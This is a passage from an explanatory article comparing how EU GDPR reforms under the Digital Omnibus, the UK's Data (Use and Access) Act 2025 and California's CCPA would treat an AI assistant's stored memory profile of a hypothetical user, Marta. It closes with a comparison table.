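The joint opinion accepted that companies need protection from abuse, but called for a test based on abusive intention rather than on whether a request served data protection. The Council's June draft adopted this approach, covering cases where the company can demonstrate an abusive intention in light of all the circumstances. One of its examples is offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. According to The Brussels Times, the October position still contains changes on "unfounded or excessive"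 requests. If these follow the June draft, they mainly write *Brillen Rottler* into the GDPR, and a company could not refuse a request because the user was switching assistants or helping researchers.

### Legitimate interests and AI

Another part of the Omnibus could affect the legal basis for memory. The Commission proposed an article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Looking up Marta's diet before suggesting a recipe is part of operating an AI assistant, so her provider could try to use the article for memory as well as for training.

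The Council's presidency removed the article in April, arguing that authorities already accept legitimate interests for AI and that the GDPR should not single out one technology. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that a compromise text of 3 September restored the article, which is also in the October position.

noyb argues that the agreed text would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful without consent, including the use of old chats from people who have never been customers of an AI company. It considers the safeguards empty because they repeat duties that already exist. Rudl reads the text more cautiously. He writes that Article 6 would remain the legal basis and that people could still object. If he is right, a provider would still have to balance its interests against Marta's. But it would start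 from a law that names its purpose as legitimate, which makes the balance easier for it to win.

Even on noyb's reading, this article would not replace the rules on special category data. The Omnibus has a separate exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system incidentally, despite measures to keep them out. Under the June draft, this exception does not cover sensitive data that people give the system while using it, so it would not cover Marta's remark about meat. The draft less clearly excludes the inference about her vote, but a provider that stores the inference to personalise answers could hardly call it incidental.

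### Parliament and the timetable

The Council had expected to agree its position in June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a Czech industry association, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. In October, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text, according to Rudl. Germany apparently objected in large part to the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is weak evidence of its view on stored profiles.

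As of early December 2026, Parliament had not adopted a position, and negotiations between the two institutions cannot start until it does. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. Parliament's work also stopped for a time because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation. Rudl reported in October that Parliament should have a position in February 2027. The EU's heads of government had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which no longer looks achievable.

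### The argument over reform

Supporters say that the GDPR costs companies too much for the protection it provides. The Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is about €11 per person in the EU, and much of it would come from changes unrelated to profiles. A relative definition of personal data could also encourage better privacy practice, because a company has less reason to remove names from vectors if its duties stay the same afterwards.

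Some supporters think the Council has abandoned the useful parts. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the Council has cut back the articles, expanded the recitals and given more power to regulators whose strict interpretations made reform necessary. The June draft partly supports his argument, because it asks the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation works. But somebody has to decide whether 20 rounded numbers can identify Marta, and an article of the GDPR could not settle that for long because the answer will change as techniques improve.

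Opponents think the reform weakens people who already have less information than the companies they deal with. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims.

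In one case, six Uber drivers used access requests to learn how the company's software matched, priced and rated them. The researchers concluded that Uber could have resisted the requests by arguing that the drivers wanted evidence for a dispute. In another case, about deactivated accounts, Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts, even if employees could have done the work.

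This test is useful because it starts from real disputes, but it cannot show how judges would have applied the new wording. It also covers the Commission's proposal rather than the Council's June draft. The Council's draft would remove much of the problem with access requests, because under it gathering evidence for a genuine claim does not show an abusive intention. The point about contracts would remain in the recital.

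For stored values, the Council's drafts seem better than the Commission's original. They protect companies against manufactured claims without requiring Marta to explain why she wants to see her own profile. The revived AI article is harder to defend, because the presidency itself said in April that the article added no legal certainty for companies.

### The UK's new rule on automated decisions

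The UK amended its version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An earlier bill would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, but it lapsed before the 2024 election, and the Act did not change the definition.

Since 5 February 2026, four new articles, 22A to 22D, have replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A company may now let software make most decisions that significantly affect people without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis, such as legitimate interests. It must also tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

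If Marta moved to Leeds and asked for the same bicycle loan, the shop would not have to explain why it did not have an employee make the decision. She would have to rely on the safeguards that apply after a refusal. The EU rule also protects her before the decision, by limiting when a company can automate it.

Decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data remain as strictly limited as before. They require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. An employer that screened applicants with a score based partly on "Votes on environmental grounds" would normally need their explicit consent, even if 50 other facts went into the score.

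That makes the classification of a vector more important in the UK than in the EU. If the "environment" weight counts as a political opinion, the strict rule applies to any significant decision that uses it, whereas the permissive rule applies if it counts as a preference. Because intention matters under the ICO's guidance, a provider might be tempted to let its software learn dimensions without labels, so that nobody could say it meant to infer politics. The strict rule should still apply if the provider uses those weights to treat people differently.

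The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and it requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the result. It also limits access requests to what a company can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. Marta should still be able to get her memory entries, which are in one account, but a provider might use this limit to avoid searching old logs for traces of deleted entries.

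In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decisions that the UK protects personal data adequately, so companies can keep sending data there freely. The Commission knew about the new articles when it renewed them, which suggests that it did not consider the articles a serious departure from EU standards.

### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which has applied since 2020, defines personal information to include inferences drawn "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects her preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes, among other things. Austrian Post litigated for years over whether such inferences were personal data. Marta's vector is a list of inferred preferences, so if she lived in San Francisco, her provider could hardly deny that it was personal information. The Act applies only to businesses above certain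 thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million, but the main AI companies exceed them.

In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that businesses must disclose inferences they generate themselves if they drew them from information of a kind listed in the Act and used them to create a profile. His examples of inferences included "likely voter". This applies whether the business made the inference or bought it, and even if the underlying facts were public.

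Under the opinion, a business need not reveal trade secrets, but it must justify withholding an inference on that ground. It can usually disclose the conclusion without the algorithm. Marta could therefore expect to receive her weights but not the scoring function φ, much as in the EU. The opinion does not bind courts, though they normally give such opinions considerable weight.

Under a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. This makes it easier to apply the law to a personal LoRA, whereas a European court would first have to decide whether model weights can be personal data.

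California gives less protection in other respects. Its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. Marta could have her remark about meat deleted, but the provider could argue that it need not delete the sentence about her vote because it produced that sentence itself. She could still ask the provider to correct the sentence if it was wrong.

The Act's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. The sentence about meat might therefore receive more protection than the one about voting. Even for sensitive information, the business does not need consent in advance, so Marta would have to tell it to limit its use of the data.

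In July 2025, California's privacy agency adopted regulations that cover what the state calls automated decision-making technology. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. These businesses must notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached a result, and in many cases let people opt out.

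California's regulations define significant decisions by subject, covering lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They exclude advertising, and insurance is not on the final list. A Californian employer that rejected Marta because of a values score would be covered if no human reviewed the score properly. An insurer that used the same score might not be, whereas in the EU coverage would depend on how the decision affected her. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants can do the job and the software works without unlawful discrimination. A score for how well someone's views match a company's culture would be hard to fit within this exception, because such a match is hard to describe as ability.

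### The same profile in three places

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026, with California's coming deadline, to a provider that holds Marta's profile under her account.

| Question | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "Votes on environmental grounds" protected? | Personal data, and special category data | Personal data, and special category data | Personal information, but not on the sensitive list |
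| Is "Avoids meat for ethical reasons" protected? | Personal data, and arguably a philosophical belief | Personal data, and arguably a philosophical belief | Personal information, and arguably a philosophical belief |
| Is the preference vector covered? | Yes, because of its purpose and effect | Yes, on much the same definition | Yes, as an inference used to create a profile |
| Can she see the inferences? | Yes | Yes, after a reasonable and proportionate search | Yes, apart from trade secrets |
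| Can she have the inferences deleted? | Yes, on certain grounds | Yes, on certain grounds | Doubtful, because the right covers data collected from her |
| May software alone refuse her a loan, without sensitive data? | Only if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with notice, an explanation and usually an opt-out, by 1 January 2027 for existing systems |
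| What if the refusal uses her political opinions? | Normally needs explicit consent | Normally needs explicit consent | No additional consent rule in the privacy act |
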